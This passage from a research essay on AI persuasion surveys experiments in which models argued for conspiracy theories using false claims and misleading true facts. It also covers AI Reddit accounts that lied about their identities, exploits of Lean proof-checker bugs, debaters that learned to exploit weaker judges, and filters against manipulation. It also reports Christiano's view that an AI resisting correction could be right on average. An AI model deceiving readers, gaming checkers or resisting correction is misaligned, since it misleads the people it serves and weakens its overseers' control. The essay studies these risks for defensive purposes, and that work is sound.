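| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
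| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Except in the third row, truth had no consistent advantage. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no clear difference, because the released version would already argue for nearly any theory. In the experiment without safeguards, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. Their trust in AI rose more after the system had misled them, perhaps because it had agreed with something they already half believed.

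Making more false claims didn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Claude, with about half Grok's proportion of false claims, moved people at least as far toward the theories. The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told both to argue for a theory and to be accurate, it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it was without the instruction.

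The remaining effect came largely from true statements chosen and arranged to mislead, a practice psychologists call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

True positions had an advantage in other respects. When GPT-4o argued without safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more if it argued against a theory, compared with 7% if it argued in favour. Very large changes of mind were therefore about 2.3 times as common when the AI argued for what was nearly always the truth, and later models showed the same pattern. With a 20% prior, a ratio of 2.3 should take a reader to about 36%. Some of the gap may exist because participants started at an average of 55, which left them more room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

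People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would probably post against it rose by 22 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued in favour, the proportion who would post in support rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people fear looking foolish if they spread something false. A long reflection could use this caution by asking participants to defend their conclusions publicly before acting on them. However, the caution depends on an audience that would recognise the error, so it would not protect against a moral mistake that everyone shares.

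After researchers told people persuaded by the unsafeguarded GPT-4o that it had misled them, and an AI system rebutted its false claims, average belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. This correction combined the two defenses, discrediting the source and refuting the content, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also came within minutes, from people who knew exactly what the AI had done. A persuader won't correct his own misleading claims, so someone else would have to find the errors, perhaps with an AI critic that looks for them on the reader's behalf.

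A rule that an AI system must argue accurately protects a reader only if the persuader's system follows it. GPT-5.2 did so without special instructions. When asked to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three frontier models tested usually complied. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refused between 15% and 20% of requests to argue for conspiracies or for undermining human control, and almost all requests to argue for plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly everything, including requests to argue for mass murder. Newer models may behave differently, but a dishonest persuader needs only one capable model that will comply. Relying on this safeguard also means judging an argument by its source, because the reader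 has to know which system wrote it and under what instructions.

### What changes people's minds in a conversation

People might trust an AI system because it seems neutral, because it is patient and friendly, or because its arguments are good. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which by removing one feature at a time from conversations in which an AI system argued against a conspiracy theory. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they believed. In some versions, the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate. In others, the AI aimed to inform rather than persuade, gave replies about half as long, or sent only a single message.

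None of these changes substantially reduced the effect; only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments did. Participants' explanations also suggested that facts and arguments mattered, and conversations with more factual argument changed beliefs more than those that relied on stories or rapport.

This supports the content-based defense, because it suggests that people respond to reasons, even when they hold beliefs that psychologists had often thought immune to evidence. But the conspiracy experiments show that people also respond to invented evidence, and often can't tell it from real evidence. Ignoring the warning that the AI wanted to persuade them did these participants no harm, since the AI was usually right, but the same warning about a dishonest AI might not have made them any more careful.

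The result for shorter replies seems to conflict with the finding that AI persuades through volume. But the conspiracy experiment only had enough participants to reliably detect a halving of the effect, not a smaller drop. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its effect on policy opinions fell by about 30%, a drop that the conspiracy experiment could easily have missed. The topics also differ. A few facts chosen to answer a believer's stated reasons may settle a question about the moon landing, while opinions about taxation depend on many considerations.

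The psychologist Tom Stafford is optimistic because facts matter in persuasion. He argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models persuade people because people trust what the models tell them, and that people will stop trusting models that turn out to spread falsehoods. The experiments show little sign of this within a conversation, since people trusted the AI more after it had misled them. Over months or years it may well happen for claims that people can check, when a prediction fails or a newspaper exposes a fabrication, but moral claims never face such a test.

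### Outside the laboratory

If AI systems are very persuasive, their influence should be visible somewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterm elections and found very little. Spending on AI-made ads had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Tadepalli puts the final total at $187 million or more, about 90% of it from Republicans, who lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what he would expect if the ads had worked. He also points to covert influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report reached a real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

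The election results are weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that the experiments measured. Video ads made with AI are a different kind of persuasion, and many things besides ads can move an election by four points. Chatbots that text voters are a closer match, but Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34% of the voters contacted. If the chatbot had shifted each of them by 14 points, about as much as AI systems did in the experiments, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been about a twentieth of a point, too small for any poll to detect. The campaign therefore shows that the chatbots failed to get most voters' attention, but it is almost no evidence about how persuasive they were once they had it.

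In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) regards getting people's attention as the main obstacle to AI persuasion, and changing their minds lastingly as even harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI systems can persuade a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is modest because reaching people costs much the same whoever writes the message. The UK AI Security Institute likewise thinks it unclear whether people would have long, dense conversations with AI without being paid.

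In Forethought's own assessment, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to real-world evidence than to laboratory results. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include winning attention and building relationships, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. Linch also has doubts about one of the more striking laboratory results. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Decisions about such small amounts may not predict what people would do with larger sums.

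In one contrary case from Linch's review, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more often than 98% of human users, whereas raters in a comparable laboratory test by OpenAI had placed the same model's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally prevent laboratory researchers from using such lies, so experiments may understate what an unscrupulous persuader can achieve. Authentication would have stopped these particular lies, because the accounts' claims about themselves were false even where their arguments were sound.

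That forum resembles a long reflection more than an election does. Its members came to hear arguments against their views, and they gave those arguments the attention that the campaign chatbots failed to get. Most people today are protected from AI persuasion because they ignore most of what anyone sends them. In a long reflection, people would need to give up that protection, at least when considering what to value.

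Readers would have some protection, because the effects of persuasion fade as people forget. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, between five and ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. So one conversation does little lasting damage. But a persuader in a long reflection would have decades, and could return whenever the effect wore off. Political campaigns have already started collecting the information he would need. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the bots that text voters also record what each voter wants, and campaigns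 use the answers to shape later messages. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether people become harder to move each time.

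## Checking arguments with AI critics and formal proof

Picking the best of ten drafts helps a persuader because the reader accepts one in five of the arguments she hears for false claims. If she accepted none of them, even a million drafts wouldn't help. Mathematicians now have software that accepts almost no invalid proofs. On other subjects, a reader can have an AI critic look for errors, but critics let many more bad arguments through.

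### How a program checks a proof

Any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is even because it equals 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. A formal proof breaks an argument like this into steps that each apply a basic rule of logic or an earlier theorem, and a computer checks them all. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. If someone changes m + n to m + n + 1 in the proof above, the kernel rejects it. Notes from an MIT course describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust, and everything else, including any AI system that wrote the proof, as "untrusted search".

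A proof assistant's kernel has no information about a proof's author, so a known liar's proof counts for as much as a famous mathematician's. Eloquence makes no difference either. This is a pure case of screening off, and the reader no longer has to follow the argument herself.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

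On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library of theorems, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

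The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked Alpöge's proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

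Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also began a guide for human readers. Its second draft has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, so Rubinstein could be sure that the hypothesis was true before he could fully explain why.

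### Bugs in the checker

A persuader who can't get a bad argument past the reader may try to exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The proof was worthless because it exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, which skipped a check in one unusual kind of definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

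Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on a rival system, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can catch errors the main one misses, but not that one has ever stopped a false proof in real use.

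Since then, Lean has gained checkers that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Its formal proof shows that con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which is slightly circular, and a compiler fault could still cause errors. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, so a false proof would now have to get past both versions. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

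Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in the proof checker Lean unless someone asked it to. A dishonest persuader would ask, but would still have a harder time than one trying to fool human readers. Once anyone finds a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, the maintainers can fix it for everyone and recheck old proofs. A reader who learns that vivid anecdotes mislead her can't correct her own judgement so quickly, and other readers will have different weaknesses.

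### Proving the wrong thing

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would soon come to light, because no proof would compile. If a statement is instead too easy, a valid proof of it will compile without proving the intended theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can prove a statement named after the Riemann hypothesis without having proved the hypothesis itself.

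Some mismatches between a paper and its Lean code involve no deceit. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained its statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, was harder. An AI-generated proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

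A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that certain solutions of the equations of fluid flow break down, and found that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a paper into Lean succeeds with any valid proof of the theorem, so it may change the paper's reasoning. A persuader could therefore attach a valid formal proof to a misleading essay, and readers would credit the essay with the rigour of a different argument.

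In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting a source. Few could repeat even the check, since compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores. But this source has no stake in the answer, rival programs examine its work, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check.

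### A moral argument in Lean

Put formally, Aristotle's case for slavery derives its conclusion from a factual premise and a moral one. The proof checker Lean would accept the deduction and list both premises as assumptions. This would be useful in a long reflection, because a proof that relies on an unstated premise doesn't compile, so a persuader would have to state every premise he uses. The reader would still have to decide whether the premises are true. If she is sure that slavery is wrong, she can conclude from the same proof that at least one of them is false.

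Matching the formal statement to the intended one is harder in ethics than in mathematics. Lean needs exact definitions of words like "good" and "justified", and people who disagree about slavery are likely to disagree about those too. A persuader could define "justified" so that his conclusion follows easily, then claim in ordinary English to have proved it. Formal proof can check the steps of a moral argument, but a persuader can still mislead with its premises and definitions.

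### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 for questions too complex for people to check. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The three researchers hoped that telling the truth would be the better strategy, because each debater gains by exposing the other's falsehoods.

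Suppose a conclusion follows from ten claims, each of which follows from ten more, and so on through five levels. It then rests on 100,000 basic facts, far more than a judge could check. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the ten claims directly beneath it is false. An opponent points to that claim, then to a false claim beneath it, and so on down. After five rounds the two sides disagree about a single basic fact, which the judge can check.

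Computer scientists have a precise version of this result. By watching a long enough debate, a judge who can solve only problems that a computer solves quickly (the class P) can settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory but unlimited time (the class PSPACE, thought to be much larger). *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that researchers should focus on learning, rather than conclude from this result that people could supervise AI systems of that power, because an AI system has to acquire its answers by training.

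The procedure breaks down if the opponent can't tell which claim is false. A dishonest debater might present an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which seems 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, but the honest debater can't identify which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Moral philosophers are familiar with the problem, since an argument can reach a monstrous conclusion from premises that all seem plausible. A judge who rejects an argument only when someone finds a specific error in it will accept that conclusion.

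*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol designed by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues as progress on the problem. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into steps, and another, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. An honest estimator no longer needs to find the flaw, because in a long argument it can give every step 99.9% and the conclusion only 37%. The guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between the probabilities, and so far it applies to idealised debaters.

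### Does debate help people find the truth?

Early experiments used people as debaters. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from about 2023, describes a study in which members of New York University's debate team argued over questions about long stories. The judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. After months of practice, they answered about 84% of the questions correctly, roughly 10 points better than judges who talked to a single adviser. But they were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, even though nobody was trying to manipulate them outside the rules.

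Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people already had firm opinions about. They recruited 34 people online who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after talking to AI systems that had the relevant scientific sources. In the debate version, two systems argued opposite sides and the participant could question both. In the other version, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct in half the cases.

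| Participants | Correct before debate | After | Correct before single adviser | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people who started with mainstream views by about seven points. The single adviser hurt the mainstream group and helped the sceptics, though for the sceptics the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The adviser persuaded people who were wrong 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, and persuaded people who were right 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If someone changes their mind after talking to such an adviser, that is only weak evidence that their new view is right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

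The gain was modest once the participants' confidence is taken into account. Their Brier score was 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%, and 0.335 after a session with a single adviser, which is considerably worse. Rahman and colleagues also ran the test with AI judges, which got 78.5% right when told to imitate particular people. They used AI judges for a further set of claims about climate change, which nobody has tested with human judges.

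*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters private sources. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, simply knew more than the judges about little-known developments in science and technology. Roughly half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about half. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the debates corrected misconceptions without making people reliable. When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

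Weaker AI judges had mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although chance might explain the fall. Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss a debate. When the judges were similar, those who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, which is a reason to want judges who don't all think alike.

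The style of an argument can also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems argue over who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches with more jargon, more words, a logical fallacy or an emphasis on first impressions, and left the evidence unchanged. Among 369 people, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Individually, the four techniques had effects of 7 to 11 points, none of them distinguishable from chance.

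The researchers kept only the debates in which the rewriting changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. A persuader would select in a similar way, so the effect is probably larger than careless rhetoric would produce and smaller than a determined optimiser could achieve. The researchers also gave the techniques to only one side. If both sides had used them, the effects might have cancelled out, but the debate would have been mostly jargon.

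### When one side has the better lawyer

Debate relies on parity, the assumption that the defender's AI is as capable and as well informed as the attacker's. The legal scholar Oisin Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested what happens without it, in an experiment described in *Judge Dread?* (Suttle 2026). They took appeals on which real judges had disagreed, from courts in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four language models of different quality wrote the best arguments they could for each side, and other models decided the cases. The researchers randomly assigned the advocates to sides and repeated the procedure 24,000 times.

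The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of its cases, whereas each would have won about half if only the merits had mattered. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90%, depending on which of 20 judge set-ups decided the case. All 20 set-ups were significantly open to persuasion.

Some of this is what a good judge should do. Real judges had split on these cases, so the law allowed either answer, and a judge who ignored a better argument would be stubborn. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis's paper on the experiment, doesn't assess whether the verdicts were good. They also didn't test human judges, who may be just as easily swayed. But the hard moral questions in a long reflection would be closely balanced too, so whoever could afford the better AI advocate would win more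 often.

Suppose the strong advocate wins 95% of its cases when it is on the right side and 85% when it is on the wrong side, an average of 90%. A verdict for it has a likelihood ratio of 1.12, the same as for an argument picked from ten drafts. The weak advocate wins 15% of the time when right and 5% when wrong, so a verdict for it has a ratio of 3. A reader can therefore learn something when the weaker advocate wins, but she needs information about the sources to know which advocate that is.

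### Flagging misleading rhetoric

A critic can also read along with the user, without an opponent. In *Design Sketches*, Forethought proposes software that underlines manipulative passages in whatever someone is reading and explains each problem in a line. The software would split the text into the claims it makes or implies, then fetch relevant passages from any cited works and other background. Specialized classifiers would look for emotional language, selective quotation, buried assumptions and misused statistics. The software would estimate how much each problem mattered and show the user only the most useful warnings.

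Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading takes about 3 million tokens, assuming 30 pages of 20 sentences each, five calls to a language model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call. At late-2025 prices, this came to at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, which is too much for most people to run all the time but affordable for an essay that thousands will read. If a sentence takes about 25 tokens, a persuader can write ten drafts of the same 30 pages with 150,000 tokens, a twentieth of what it takes to check one draft.

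The evidence that such warnings help is mixed. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, such as appeals to fear, authority or a hidden conspiracy. They then gave some people and language models a briefing on these strategies, with a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. On a seven-point scale, an AI evaluator rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones without the briefing, and 2.06 points more believable with it.

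Among 749 American adults, the average gain from the briefing was 0.23 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims and close to zero on familiar ones. The briefing didn't make people doubt true claims. The reminder may matter a good deal, since one language model given the list of strategies without it became more suspicious of true claims and judged worse than before. A moral reformer who describes a slave ship will set off warnings about emotional language, and readers who treat those warnings as refutations will dismiss her.

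Persuaders can also use the flagging software to avoid being flagged. Forethought would offer it to writers to help them remove accidental distortions, and a dishonest writer could use it to revise until no warnings remain. Any distortions left would be ones the software can't detect, probably including a misleading choice of true facts. If someone may have revised a text this way, the absence of warnings is weak evidence that the text is honest, even when the critic still serves the reader.

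### Training a critic without an answer key

Lean's maintainers learned that their kernel was wrong when it accepted a proof of something impossible. People who build AI critics for moral arguments have no comparable signal when a critic is wrong. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of epistemic misalignment, the risk that powerful tools for thinking steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. The risk exists wherever there is no ground truth to train on, and Forethought considers it greatest in conceptual research, where it is hard to tell an analysis that clarifies a question from one that merely feels satisfying.

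Without ground truth, developers would probably train the critic on human approval. For example, the critic might produce ten analyses of an argument about the moral status of animals, and the developers would reinforce the one that raters found most helpful. If the raters judge no better than the reader who was sent the best of ten drafts, their approval is just as weak a sign that an analysis is sound. Even if everyone involved were honest, training would favour whatever convinces the raters, and over millions of rounds the critic would learn their blind spots more thoroughly than any human persuader could. Readers would then use the critic to guard against arguments that exploit those same blind spots.

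Replacing the human raters with AI raters moves the difficulty to training the AI raters. Forethought asks how to ensure that small errors in the first systems shrink, rather than grow, as each generation judges the next. It suggests looking for forms of self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with one another, that there is some reason to expect will favour truth. Debate is the best-developed candidate. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

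Those experimenters could tell improvement from exploitation because they knew the answers to the problems. Developers training a critic on moral questions would see only that the judges were convinced more often. Forethought's example of what could follow is that people might hand the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or refuse moral consideration to conscious ones. It admits that it has no clear picture of a solution.

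## Judging a moral argument by its effects or by its speaker

Nobody knows how to train a critic that reliably recognises unsound moral arguments, but an AI system might still predict how an argument will affect its reader. In the comments under his post *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano argued that such predictions could protect people from manipulation, and Wei Dai doubted it.

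### What a filter could tell its user

Christiano thought that by the time AI systems could write dangerous messages, most people in his scenario would never see hostile ones. Dai asked how they would manage that without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Christiano answered that attackers usually can't force anyone to look at information, and compared the situation to how people live with bullets today. He would ignore strangers, and automated systems would read most other messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended, so that he could skip the message or read it with care. Deposits and legal liability would make attacks expensive even when these systems missed them.

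A manipulator who picks a message because it will probably change Christiano's mind must have predicted his reaction. Christiano expects filters to work because a defender of similar ability can make the same prediction and warn him if he would not endorse the reason for the change. In Hackenburg's experiments, a second model picked the reply it expected to shift opinion most, and anyone with a copy of that model could have seen the same scores.

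Christiano acknowledged that the attacker still chooses where to strike, while the defender has to guard everything. He expected the people who are easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while, though many might regain it later. He compared the problem to cybersecurity and thought it didn't seem especially hard in principle, but might be too hard for civilization to cope with.

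Dai then described an attack in which he tells his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano accepts a certain moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The assistant avoids anything that Christiano's filter would flag. Dai asked how the filter could distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about ethics, and asked for an example of a sentence the filter might show its user.

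Christiano replied that the right warning depends on the attack. If a message will lead him to a false inference, the filter should explain the mistake. If it contains a threat, the filter should help him follow whatever policy on threats he prefers. Neither remedy fits Dai's case, in which the argument contains a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his AI can detect. The filter could still report that the conversation will probably raise his confidence in the theory by ten points. But a sound argument for a true theory would raise it too, so the warning wouldn't help him decide whether to read on.

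### Modelling an uncompromised speaker

Dai's tentative answer to his own question was that Christiano's AI could keep a probability distribution over what an uncompromised Dai might say. The AI would treat anything at the edge of that distribution as possible evidence that an AI-powered attack had compromised Dai and was using him. This is an unusually detailed source-based defense, which the AI could apply without evaluating the moral theory Dai was arguing for.

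He immediately saw a problem. Honest people change their minds, so the filter would also have to predict how an uncompromised Dai would change his. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion by his own thinking and wanted to discuss it, his AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would treat this as suspicious and might block him, and ask if he was sure he wanted to say it. Some people would keep quiet, and moral progress would then depend less on what people think than on "what AI filters expect and let pass".

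Such a filter could silence many honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags unusual remarks of a kind that honest speakers make in one of every 1,000 conversations and compromised speakers make in one of every 20. If 1% of speakers are compromised, about two-thirds of the people it flags will be honest. Many of them will have said something new, which is what participants in a long reflection most need to hear. A filter trained on conversations in Aristotle's Athens would have flagged an honest opponent of slavery.

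Bad filters could also become permanent. People who wanted to improve them would have to discuss how they should work, and a proposal to change someone's filter looks much like an attempt to get past it. Dai feared that if the models weren't good enough early on, nobody could safely collaborate on better ones.

Christiano said he had in mind looking directly at the effects of what someone says, rather than modeling the speaker and estimating whether he is malicious. In principle this is better for reformers, who would not have to be predictable as long as their arguments brought listeners closer to what those listeners would conclude after good deliberation. He offered a simple model of how an AI system could take account of a message's effects.

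### Why an attacker can't steer a well-informed AI

Suppose a reader's AI system will act on her behalf on some moral question, such as what share of its income a society should save for people born more than a century from now. The model has four parts:

- X is the judgement she would reach after ideal deliberation.
- M is the message that an attacker sends her.
- X′ is the judgement she actually reaches, through whatever deliberation her society makes possible, after reading M.
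- X″ is the AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′, and the AI acts on this estimate.

The attacker wants to change what the AI does. He can't change X, so he sends M to distort X′ and hopes that X″ will follow. Christiano claims that this fails under parity, which here means that the AI knows everything the attacker knows. The attacker then can't predict which way M will move X″. If he can predict which way M will move X′, so can the AI, and it will treat her judgement as weaker evidence about X.

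The claim about X″ follows from a theorem in probability, the law of iterated expectations. It states that a rational person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold after learning more. A forecaster who is sure that she will put the chance of rain ten points higher tomorrow has no reason to wait, and should raise it now. Write E[X | information] for the best estimate of X given some information. Since X″ is E[X | what the AI knows],

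E[X″ | what the attacker knows] = E[X | what the attacker knows]

The equation holds only if the AI knows at least as much as the attacker. Its right-hand side is the attacker's honest estimate of X, which doesn't depend on the message he chooses, because sending a message doesn't change what ideal deliberation would conclude. So whatever he sends, he must expect the AI's estimate to match his own on average. If he could foresee that M would add ten points to X″, the AI could foresee it too and would already have corrected its estimate.

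Suppose that, before the reader has thought about the question, the AI estimates the right savings rate at 30%, give or take 10 points. If her own deliberation is also typically off by 10 points in either direction, the AI should give its estimate and hers equal weight.

| The attacker's message | Her judgement (X′) | The AI's estimate (X″) |
|---|---|---|
| He sends none | 40% | 35% |
| It adds exactly 20 points, and the AI knows this | 60% | 35% |
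| It adds 20 points on average, give or take 20, and the AI knows this | 60% | 32% |
| It adds 20 points, and the AI doesn't know this | 60% | 45% |

When the AI knows the exact size of the push, it subtracts 20 points and loses no information. When it knows only the average, it can't tell how much of her judgement is her own, so it gives that judgement a weight of one-sixth instead of one-half. The attacker gains influence only in the last row, where the AI accepts the inflated figure without correcting it.

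The third row shows that an attacker can do harm without steering the AI toward a particular conclusion. By making the reader's judgement unreliable, he keeps the AI close to the estimate it started with. That would satisfy someone who benefits from present arrangements and fears where reflection might lead, as it would have satisfied many slaveholders.

The model also protects the AI's estimate but not the reader's, which is still 60%. If the AI acts on 35%, it overrides her, and if it does what she asks, the attacker has succeeded. Christiano listed this among the model's simplifications, noting that he wants AI systems to defer to people in a way quite different from treating their judgements as evidence. In comments on an earlier post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) had said that an AI should serve the preferences a person would have on reflection. He argued that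 if a well-calibrated AI that understands people decides to resist correction, it should be right on average. A commenter pointed out that people will often disagree with their reflective selves, so an AI serving the reflective self is likely to leave the present one unhappy. In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, where judgement stays with people, X′ decides what happens, and the AI can help only by warning the reader before M takes effect.

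### An attacker who always picks the strongest reply

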